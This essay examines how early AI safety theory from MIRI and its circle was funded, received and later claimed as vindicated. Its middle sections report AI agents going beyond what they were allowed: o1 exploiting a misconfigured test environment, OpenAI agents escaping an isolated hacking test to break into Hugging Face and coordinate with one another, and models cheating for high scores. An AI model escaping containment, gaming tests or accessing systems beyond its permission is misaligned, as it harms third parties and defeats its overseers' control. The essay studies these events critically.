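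By December 2025 Lightcone needed about $2 million to carry on as before, and Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down if he couldn't raise $1.4 million. By June 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 raised, although that total may not include gifts made by other routes. This time Habryka estimated Lightcone's share of the credit for particular projects. He gave it about 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario for which it had built the website, and disclosed that the team that wrote the scenario put the share closer to 15%. If two parties with full knowledge of a project less than a year old differed by a factor of two, estimates of credit for a whole field over twenty years must be far less reliable.

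Habryka also listed LessWrong's worst predictions, including that neural networks were unpromising, and reprinted one critic's advice not to donate. These admissions gave readers reasons to withhold money, which makes the rest of what he wrote more credible. But given his readership, they may also have helped him raise money. One donor, Emet Hirsch, explained his gift by calling Lightcone and its community "unusually honest".

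Lightcone can claim descent from LessWrong so openly partly because few of its remaining funders are cautious institutions. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $2.96 million over two years, but $370,000 of that was an "exit grant" for its work outside LessWrong. Lightcone now relies mostly on private individuals, and says that most large funders stay away for political or reputational reasons. Many of its remaining donors read LessWrong and are unlikely to think less of Lightcone for saying that the site matters.

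### What Open Philanthropy paid for

MIRI was in a different position in 2016, when the grantmaker with the most money for AI safety was deciding what to do about it. MIRI received $500,000 that August, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016). That same month, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced $5.56 million for its launch at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped that an academic centre would help establish AI safety research as a field.

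The largest early grant was $30 million from Open Philanthropy (2017) to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Good Ventures recorded that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. When a reader suggested that Open Philanthropy had money to spend and nowhere else to put it, the blogger Hoffman (2017) replied in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this contradicted Open Philanthropy's stated reason, which was that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership and not from the money.

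MIRI's funding also grew. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support at a higher level, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a later grant.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Average per year | Stated reason or arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 for 1 year | $0.5 million | Several reasons, including early work on value alignment, despite doubts about the research |
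| Berkeley centre | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over 5 years | $1.1 million | To establish an academic field |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over 3 years | $10 million | Partnership, with a board seat |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over 3 years | $1.25 million | A very positive outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 over 2 years | $1.3 million | A committee for effective altruism grants investigated |

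The first MIRI grant is the best documented. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from the agent foundations agenda. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics shared the reviewing. They found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers also largely agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

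There are reasons to be cautious about this verdict. All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems*, which set out a different agenda, so they had their own views about what the field should do. Christiano had also worked with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic about it. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. MIRI thought its strongest result was on logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. That result got no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

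After the reviews, Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave a smaller sum, partly because it might have misjudged the research and partly because MIRI could draw more technical people into the field. A third reason was early theory's place in the field's history. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had been writing in depth about value alignment since 2001, when very few others were, and its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should have some support "in recognition of these contributions". Open Philanthropy had looked into this history itself, and noted that others had discussed the risks of AI before MIRI.

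The funder also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, a researcher who used one of MIRI's ideas would have had a reason not to mention where it came from. This is one funder's impression, and it doesn't show that any particular author left out a source for that reason. But it dates from 2016, so nobody invented it later to explain a missing citation.

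Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date, and MIRI's autumn fundraiser listed it among the big recent developments, next to the new paper on logical induction. The announcement described the grant as money to study the questions in MIRI's two agendas, whereas Good Ventures recorded its purpose as general support. The description wasn't false, since MIRI could spend general support on its agendas, but a donor could easily have concluded that the funder believed in agent foundations, when it had just spent months failing to be convinced.

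### Dewey's reasons for doubt

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. In 2017 he publicly explained his doubts, stressing that colleagues disagreed with parts of his account. He discussed only "highly reliable agent design", which covers the first four topics of the 2014 agenda, from world-models to Vingean reflection.

Dewey began by making the best case he could for the work. Advanced AI will have huge effects, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. So they should first work out what good reasoning is. Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory.

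He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the systems people actually build. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix an AI system, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to connect such axioms to the best systems of the day. He put the chance that the work would apply to advanced AI at perhaps 25%. Because few AI researchers supported the work, he put the chance that it would significantly help at about 20%, assuming little other alignment research existed. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research, because he thought that training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising and, if it worked, would leave little for MIRI's theory to do.

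Soares replied that he was worried about choices that look minor early in a design but are very hard to undo. He gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still causing security holes decades later. He expected basic theory to help with many kinds of failure at once, much as probability theory helps in machine learning. He also thought a flawed design would more likely fail to work than cause a catastrophe.

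They also differed over how much it matters that few experts were interested. Dewey was knowingly inconsistent about this. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few philosophers had taken it up. He declined to make the same excuse for agent design, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, which suggested that they had understood them. He also knew of no experts who had studied the agent design work seriously and thought well of it, as a few philosophers had with the decision theory.

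Even so, he did not want the work to stop. He thought a 10% chance of being useful justified some support, especially since few others would pay for it, and that MIRI was about the right size. Later that year, Open Philanthropy found the kind of expert he had been missing. This machine learning researcher, who had an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety, wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy more than doubled MIRI's annual funding, though it remained sceptical on balance. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because by then it had made several other grants in the area.

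### Why "agent foundations"

A funder that doesn't trust its own judgement of technical work has to ask who else values that work. MIRI could gain from such a funder by pointing to its early influence and by describing its work in terms a computer science professor would accept. Researchers elsewhere had reason to do only the second, and if Open Philanthropy was right about MIRI's reputation, mentioning MIRI could hurt them. This fits Ngo's recollection that Open Philanthropy pushed hard for engagement with machine learning's way of thinking.

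The name "agent foundations" looks like one chosen to sound respectable. It replaced a title containing the word "superintelligence", and MIRI announced the change a month before the grant. A suspicious reader could conclude that MIRI renamed its programme to please the funder.

The account from MIRI's side only partly supports this. Someone writing on MIRI's behalf in a later forum discussion gave two reasons for the name. Some people, possibly including Russell (the writer put a question mark after his name), thought it described the research better to outsiders, and MIRI wanted to distinguish the programme from its new machine learning agenda. The first reason shows concern for how the work looked from outside. The second matches MIRI's note of July 2016, written before anyone had reason to defend the name. Neither reason involves money. If the name was meant to win over Open Philanthropy,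 it did little good, since the reviewers judged the papers under that name and were unimpressed. The same writer thought "agency foundations" would have been better, because the aim was to understand how agency works, not to build an agent that pursues open-ended goals.

The name "agent foundations" has since become ambiguous. In the same discussion, the MIRI writer used it for the 2014 agenda or a slightly extended version from 2018, while another participant used it for any research into the foundations of agency. The claim that agent foundations shaped later work is much easier to support in the broad sense.

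Critics can make the opposite mistake by quoting Open Philanthropy's reservations as a verdict on all early theory. The papers it reviewed, and Dewey's 10%, concerned agent design. Dewey wrote that MIRI's other topics, value specification and error tolerance, had attracted much more interest from AI researchers. People at Russell's centre were publishing on both, including on corrigibility, and Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

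## How to judge the claim that the early theorists were proved right

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to judge MIRI's theory without any highly capable AI systems to compare it with. Such systems now exist, and some writers think their behaviour has proved the early theorists right. A vindication narrative is a retrospective that presents later events as such proof.

### The narrative at its strongest

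Yudkowsky and Soares set out the underlying argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training strengthens whatever internal tendencies earn good scores, and those tendencies need not match what the engineers intended. They think that in a system much smarter than people, such a mismatch would lead to the conflict over resources and control that Bostrom had described, and that people would not survive it.

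One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. A mistake in the setup gave o1 access to the system that ran the servers, so o1 started a new copy of the server with a command to print the secret text it was looking for. Yudkowsky and Soares took this as a sign that training for success produces systems that behave as if they want to succeed.

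If the early theorists' main prediction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so claims that they were proved right rely on smaller signs. The most striking came in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that, over several months, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exploited at least one unknown software flaw to escape. They then found ways to communicate, took on different roles and left information for later agents.

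In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long been close to the rationalist community, argued that the early theorists were proved right. Some people had said that the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to do, and he replied that this is "how misalignment was always going to work". In the best-known thought experiment about misaligned AI, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is only doing what it was told. Many people had stopped taking the story seriously because language models seemed to imitate people and have no goals of their own. Alexander thinks models gained goals once companies trained them to succeed at long tasks, and he called the attack a "textbook-perfect" case.

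Pueyo went further in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*. He argued that because the attack was "exactly what doomers predicted", their other predictions had become more likely, including that AI systems will copy themselves across the internet and try to neutralise people.

This is a serious argument. A few theorists with almost no data described a kind of behaviour years before any machine was capable of it. Many experts dismissed them, but the behaviour later appeared. If the theorists were right for the right reasons, they deserve more trust about what comes next.

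MIRI's need for donors can't explain why Alexander and Pueyo make this case, though both have an interest in keeping their readers. Soares sounded more restrained in DT Next's *Loss of control*, where he said the attack was possibly a "big moment" and "in a sense, GPT's first felony". When more than 1,000 employees of AI companies later signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development, Soares called the letter too little, too late. Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, urged him to accept it as a win. Another commentator, in *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, wanted OpenAI to give "just one tiny nod in the direction of MIRI".

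MIRI now runs a daily commentary, introduced in *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, that is separate from its main website. The absence of a reaction on the main site would therefore be weak evidence that MIRI hasn't reacted.

### Why the past looks predictable

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, titled its analysis of the attack *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Alexander called the attack "the world's most predictable thing". Both may be right, but people are poor judges of how predictable an event was once they know it happened.

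The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975. He gave students a passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group didn't learn how the war ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred.

| Outcome | Average probability, students told nothing | Average probability, students told this outcome had happened |
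|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students who had read an ending, whichever one it was, thought it much more likely than students who had read none did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but their answers still shifted towards it. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the passage they considered relevant.

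That last finding matters most for anyone rereading early theory. Someone who knows about the Hugging Face attack will notice the old sentences about machines escaping confinement and pass over the pages about other things. Yudkowsky knows this danger, since he described the Gurkha experiment in a 2007 essay on hindsight bias.

Hindsight can also make the early theorists look wrong. By 2023 chatbots were polite and mostly did what people meant, and some readers then misremembered the same texts as claiming that machines would be too stupid to understand human wishes.

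### Scoring a prediction

The remedy is to check the original wording and its date. The usual source for the paperclip story is a 2003 article by Bostrom, in which a superintelligence has paperclip manufacture as its top goal. Alexander's retelling, in which a machine takes someone's instruction too far, is close to this. But Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the story to be about designers who aim for a sensible goal and end up with a system that has an arbitrary one, such as filling space with tiny shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. LessWrong's reference page now lists "squiggle maximizer" as the preferred name for this reason.

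The attack fits Bostrom's version fairly well, because the agents were working on a test OpenAI had given them. It would fit Yudkowsky's version only if they had acquired a goal nobody intended. METR, which helped investigate, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This is weak evidence of an unintended goal, since knowing how a test is scored also helps with passing it.

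Judging the claim fairly also requires describing the event without borrowing the prediction's vocabulary. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. Alexander himself lists the mitigating facts: it was a hacking test, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and some experts thought OpenAI had set up the environment badly. Describing the event as "an AI rebelled" makes it sound like a confirmed prophecy, while "a system told to break into computers, with some safeguards off, broke into the wrong ones" makes it sound like an industrial accident.

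A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival views made the event less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early theory implied an 80% chance of such an incident by 2026. Someone who thought language models would keep imitating helpful people might have said 5%. The attack would then multiply the odds of early theory relative to that view by 16. But someone who expected ordinary reward hacking to get worse as systems improved, as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016, might have said 60%. Relative to that view, the odds would rise by only a third.

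The agents' hacking skill is even weaker evidence for early theory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already led people to expect this skill from frontier models. It treats the fact that the models used the skill just to cheat on a test as a separate matter, and early theory has a better claim to having predicted that.

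Early theory goes beyond a general worry about cheating by predicting that a capable system will treat people as obstacles and take control from them. Paul Christiano compared the attack with this prediction in a series of public lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but mainly lacked "seeing humans as obstacles to be overcome" and the ambition to take over fully. He still puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

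A defender of early theory can answer that only smarter systems would go that far. This fits what Bostrom wrote, but it also means that the absence of such behavior in July could not have counted against him. Pueyo's inference from the confirmed prediction to the remaining ones is therefore weaker than it looks, because the remaining ones are those on which early theory and its more moderate rivals differ.

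In a large enough literature, almost any detail will match something. NPR reports that some agents gave up their remaining computing resources to collect information for other agents. An admirer of MIRI's decision theory might see this as the cooperation between copies that the 2014 agenda discussed. A critic might call it a failed prediction by Omohundro, who expected AI systems to acquire resources, though Omohundro could reply that agents with a shared goal have no reason to compete for them. But the agenda was about how an ideal agent should reason and made no forecast about language models, so at most it anticipated this behavior.

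The most specific forecasts are also the most recent. Alexander's best evidence is the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which argued that training models to act as agents would give them goals based on success at tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar point in their book the same year. These forecasts were good, but the forecasters had already seen o1 and its successors, so early theory can't deserve all the credit. It may deserve some, because the forecasters also knew the early literature.

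The misses belong in the same list, including the LessWrong view that neural networks were unpromising and MIRI's decision to leave reinforcement learning agents out of its main argument. The longest dispute is over another miss, the early theorists' expectations about language.

### Barnett's argument about human values

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, maintained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic. Much of the quarrel that followed came from running together three different achievements:

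- **Understanding:** the system knows what people value.
- **Specification:** people have something they can consult that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- **Motivation:** the system acts to bring about the outcomes that people would call good.

Barnett argued that MIRI had thought both specification and motivation would be hard, and that specification now looked much easier. A machine that understands human values may lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone gives its designers nothing they can use. But GPT-4 answered moral questions sensibly and generally did what people meant. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, and he did not claim that anyone had solved motivation.

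The evidence comes mainly from five texts: Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Bensinger's essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013), a 2016 paper by Soares on value learning, a 2017 talk by Soares, and the 2017 version of the agent foundations agenda.

| Text | What it says | Where it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes essay | A device that grants wishes gets your mother out of a burning building by throwing her out. The wish left out most of what you cared about. | The device understands nothing, so the story doesn't show whether a cleverer one could fill in the gaps. |
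| Genie essay | A superintelligence would learn what its makers had meant and still follow the flawed goal they had coded. | "Doesn't care" could mean that it ignores their intentions or that it ignores their instructions. Barnett thinks Bensinger meant their intentions. |
| Value learning paper | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." | "Safely" could refer to the quality of the answers or to the danger of the machine that extracts them. |
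| 2017 talk | Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room because its objective left things out. Most of the critical work is in learning the right objective and connecting the system to it. | Soares names both specification and motivation and doesn't say which is harder. |
| Agenda | A system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. Writing out people's intentions by hand is implausible, so it must learn them. | Each side can quote half of the passage. |

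Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model people accurately. He said the difference between predicting what people want and wanting it was central to his thinking, and that anyone who had concluded otherwise through "clever textual close reading" had gone wrong somewhere. The genie essay and the agenda support his account, which matters because people's memories of their earlier views are unreliable once they know the outcome. But this evidence doesn't rebut Barnett, who had said in his post that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that modeling people would be hard.

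Yudkowsky's better reply was that complexity matters because nobody has a reliable way of putting any chosen goal into a system's preferences, and the more complicated the goal, the more places the process can go wrong. The wishes essay was one step in that argument. He never meant it to prove that machines would fail to predict what people wish for.

Barnett accepted another participant's summary of the disagreement. In his view, designers no longer have to transfer the whole of human values into a machine, because a short instruction to ask GPT what is good might be enough. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows nothing about its situation, whereas a language model inside the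 machine could have access to all the machine's information.

I think this exchange matters more than the argument over quotations.

 

A pointer to human values is useful only if training can make a system follow it, and companies were already trying to do this. A participant noted that reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, start out as pretrained language models and so build on what those models have learned about people. Training was therefore already using models' understanding of people, which supports Barnett's view.

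The evidence is mixed. Christiano argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. o3's answers to METR about its cheating show that a system can know what someone wants and still do something else, as MIRI had said. This supports the distinction between understanding and motivation, but it can't settle what MIRI wrote about specification.

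The appeal to "caring" is hard to test. One critic asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any. If no observation of a present-day model could show that it cares, no amount of good behaviour could count against MIRI. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shared MIRI's reading of the old texts, avoided this problem by saying he would change his mind if users couldn't trick a model into dropping its guardrails, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. He also thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem had always been to make powerful ones care robustly. This is a different claim from saying that models don't care at all, and it is easier to defend.

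Bensinger made the most useful concession when he wrote that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict AI would achieve GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels" of language ability so early, before AI could match people in general science. He called this "an update to some of our models of AI" but denied that it made alignment look much easier. He was fairly sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that machines would master language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have replied that this solved a major part of the problem.

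The order in which abilities arrive does matter, though. If machines understand people only once they are superintelligent, designers have no safe machine to consult while they work out what to build, so they need a theory that doesn't depend on one. If machines understand people well years earlier, designers can use that understanding to judge outputs, or have a system reason in plain text that people can read, as one of Bensinger's critics suggested. MIRI had itself explored readable reasoning in its Visible Thoughts Project.

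The early theorists were right to separate understanding from motivation but wrong about the order of events. Barnett is right that they considered specification a hard problem, and Bensinger is right that they never considered it the only one. It is still unclear how much easier the actual order makes alignment, and quoting texts from 2007 or 2016 can't settle that.

### Takeoff speed and "deconfusion"

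The early theorists seem at first to have been more clearly wrong about the speed of AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project's AI might improve itself so fast that the rest of the world could not keep up. Christiano argued in 2018 for a slower takeoff. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Christiano "has been vindicated in his arguments for a much slower takeoff" than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Much of the same essay criticises Christiano's decisions at OpenAI, so Ngo had no obvious wish to flatter him.

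Christiano predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Neither has happened, so by his own test the question is undecided. However, AI systems improved over several years, in public and at several companies, before any of them became superintelligent. That counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a single project pulling ahead unnoticed. It doesn't rule out a sudden acceleration later, and Christiano now expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research.

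The other case concerns the purpose of agent foundations. If MIRI meant its mathematics as the design for a safe machine, the success of language models seriously undermined that project, because companies built them without the mathematics. MIRI's defenders reply that the aim was "deconfusion", or learning to think about intelligent machines without talking nonsense. If so, it hardly matters that nobody built a system from the theory.

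There is early evidence for this defence. Ngo notes that in 2015 Soares said the research was guided by asking what MIRI would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. In a 2018 dialogue, the character who speaks for Yudkowsky repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from the research to its applications. MIRI began using the word "deconfusion" in 2018, but Soares had already described the approach in 2015, so it was not invented afterwards to excuse a failure.

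There is also evidence on the other side. As Ngo understands it, MIRI thought that aligning systems built by ordinary deep learning was probably infeasible, and used this to justify trying to build its own advanced AI based on agent foundations. He relies partly on a comment by Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, so his account needs support from MIRI's own papers. The 2014 agenda's comparison with chess allows either reading, because Shannon's account of ideal play made chess clearer to think about, and programmers also built programs that approximated it.

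The two purposes are compatible, since people can try to become less confused in order to build something. A retrospective goes wrong when it uses the modest purpose to excuse the failures and the ambitious one to claim the successes. Anyone who defends the work as deconfusion should be able to name a mistake that researchers stopped making because of it.

### A retrospective without donors

If fundraising were the source of bias in these histories, an institute that had closed for good should write a less biased one. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, closed in 2024 after 19 years. Sandberg (2024), who had worked there since its early years, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and called it an "epitaph". He warned readers that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

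His claim of vindication is modest. He recalls that the institute was unusual in thinking that AI might become transformative in the not-too-distant future and that the most radical possibilities were worth examining. He writes that progress in the 2010s "vindicated to some extent" this exploration, and that progress in the 2020s perhaps did so even more. He credits the institute with choosing an important subject early. He also describes its arguments that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour and that dangerous behaviour is a common result of careless design, but doesn't say that events confirmed them.

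Sandberg also credits a dissenter, Eric Drexler, a colleague at the institute who had criticised much of AI safety research for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent with goals. In a 2019 report, Drexler argued that many separate AI services could do most of the work instead. Sandberg says this "prefigured many of the later developments". That was a reasonable verdict in 2024, when most people used language models to answer questions. It looks less convincing after a summer in which long-running agents broke into another company. Because such verdicts can change, the date of the verdict matters as much as the date of the prediction.

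The report covers the theorists' errors much less well than their successes. Under "Where we failed", Sandberg lists only organisational failures: too little attention to university politics, clumsy communication with the rest of Oxford, and an informal structure that the institute outgrew. He mentions no mistaken arguments or failed forecasts. He cites a paper in which Bostrom predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. He notes that such forecasts depend on assumptions about the brain, but doesn't say whether this one was right.

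Sandberg calls two of the institute's old mission statements boastful and admits that some of its early research may have served grant requirements more than its real aims. But his report omits the institute's intellectual failures, as a fundraising appeal would. Fundraising can't be the reason, since the institute no longer needed donations. He may have been influenced by affection for old colleagues, or by the convention that an obituary is kind. The former staff also had careers to continue, and Sandberg ends with advice for anyone who wants to start a similar institute. We can't tell from the report which of these mattered most, but it does show that a history can omit an institution's intellectual failures even when the institution isn't seeking money.

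## How to read the history given in AI laboratories' research papers

Researchers at AI laboratories want other researchers to read their papers and work on the same problems, though they don't ask readers for donations. In 2016, attracting other researchers was awkward for anyone writing about AI accidents, because some AI academics had criticised the best-known book on the subject, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as speculative.

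### What "Concrete Problems" credits and omits

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion of accidents had mostly highlighted "extreme scenarios", citing Bostrom. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". For this criticism they cited Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, two AI researchers who had written responses to Bostrom's book.

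Amodei and colleagues return to the early theorists near the end of their paper, under the heading "Futurist Community", after a paragraph about engineers who verify aircraft software. They list four papers for the Future of Humanity Institute and five for MIRI. They write that MIRI had studied some of the same issues, including wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and had not focused much on modern machine learning.

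So the paper doesn't hide early theory, but how much it credits depends on the problem.

| Problem | Earlier work that Amodei and colleagues credit | Link to early theory |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase on its way to a mess | A 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, which had "discussed informally" a version of the problem | Yes, they acknowledge a forerunner |
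| Reward hacking | Papers on wireheading, and a 2011 paper about a "delusion box" that lets an agent distort its own perceptions | Yes, for wireheading |
| Scalable oversight: people can check only a little of what the system does | An essay on Christiano's own blog, on which part of the discussion "draws heavily" | Arguable |
| Safe exploration: the robot must not learn about sockets by mopping them | A sizable machine learning literature | None shown |
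| Distributional shift: the system meets conditions unlike its training | Machine learning, statistics and econometrics | None shown |

Scalable oversight is hard to classify because of Christiano's background. In *What just happened?*, Ngo notes that Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had written several agent foundations papers. But by 2015 he was developing a different approach from MIRI's. If his essay counts as early theory, his disagreements with MIRI should too.

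The table also helps readers check a lineage claim made by outsiders. Roytburg and Miller write that the paper "operationalized" the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They connect side effects to Bostrom's paperclip story, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a superintelligence. The comparisons are reasonable, but Amodei and colleagues don't make them. "Operationalized" suggests that the six researchers started with Bostrom's worries and turned them into experiments. That may be partly true of side effects and reward hacking, but safe exploration and distributional shift already had their own literatures.

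Two omissions look odd. Amodei and colleagues don't cite the 2014 agenda, although its "domesticity" problem, keeping an agent's effects small, is close to the problem of side effects. They also don't cite MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility, although they discuss agents that stop people from shutting them down and cite two other papers on the subject. Armstrong, who had co-written the MIRI paper, also co-wrote one of those two.

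The most likely explanation is that they cited the newest work. Both papers on shutdown date from 2016, as do four of the five MIRI papers they list. But four of those five MIRI papers are about logic, prediction or decision theory, and only one, on limiting how hard a system optimises, is obviously about safety. Someone who knew MIRI only from this list would find "more philosophical" a fair description, though someone who had read the agenda's sections on error tolerance and value specification might not.

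Readers can easily infer too much from a bibliography, though. The reference for Armstrong's LessWrong post gives a title and a year but doesn't name the site, whereas the references for blog posts by Christiano and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt include web addresses. The omission was probably careless formatting rather than embarrassment about LessWrong, since several ordinary academic papers in the same list have equally bare entries.

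The acknowledgements show more contact with early theory than the "Futurist Community" paragraph suggests. Amodei and colleagues thank Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, philosophers who had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. They also thank Karnofsky and Dewey of Open Philanthropy, and two of the papers they cite on wireheading are by Dewey.

### What the framing achieved

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) reached its intended readers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the earlier paper's list of problems a "commonly cited taxonomy" and compares three of the five with failures of real systems, looking for aspects of the failures that the taxonomy misses. The comparison is critical, but it starts from the 2016 definition of an accident, and critics don't usually adopt definitions from work they consider science fiction.

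We can't measure how much of this success came from the paper's distance from Bostrom. The authors' companies and universities would have won them a hearing anyway. The paper also suggested experiments that a graduate student could start on, such as filling a toy environment with vases and testing whether an agent learns to avoid them without being told to. Open Philanthropy's impression that researchers feared being associated with MIRI makes it plausible, though no more than that, that the framing helped.

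### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of framing "boundary-work". In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he studied how scientists describe the difference between science and everything else when their authority or funding depends on it. He set aside the question of what the difference really is.

One of Gieryn's examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who gave public lectures when scientists competed for standing with both clergymen and engineers. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing even if it had no use when he compared it with engineering. He chose the description that suited the rival, but Gieryn thought there was truth in both, so boundary-work can be honest.

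"Concrete Problems" separates "practical", "empirical" and "modern" work from work that is "futurist", "speculative" or "philosophical". But its authors cite people in the second group, thank some of them, and hope their own work will reduce long-term risks as well as short-term ones, so they weren't trying to expel anyone. One of the six had written papers for the programme they were distancing themselves from.

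"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also tries to extend machine learning to cover a subject that mostly theorists had studied. Its section on reward hacking considers the view that a bad objective just shows a designer's incompetence and isn't a topic for machine learning research. The paper replies that these failures have general causes, such as a robot's inability to see everything it is supposed to affect, and that researchers can study those causes. Leaving out superintelligence probably made it easier for machine learning researchers to accept the rest.

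Unlike Tyndall, the authors don't seem to have changed their description to suit the audience. When four of them advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers that year, they had no machine learning reviewers to please, yet they were at least as unenthusiastic. Ngo also mentions a 2014 discussion between Amodei and Yudkowsky as a useful source for Amodei's early views. Readers could use it to check whether he was more willing to discuss extreme scenarios with someone who already took them seriously.

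### Amodei's argument with the theorists

By 2026 Amodei was running Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates Amodei's long essay on the dangers of AI to late January. thezvi writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was meant for someone who knows the basics but hasn't thought much about the subject. Such a reader won't know where the arguments came from.

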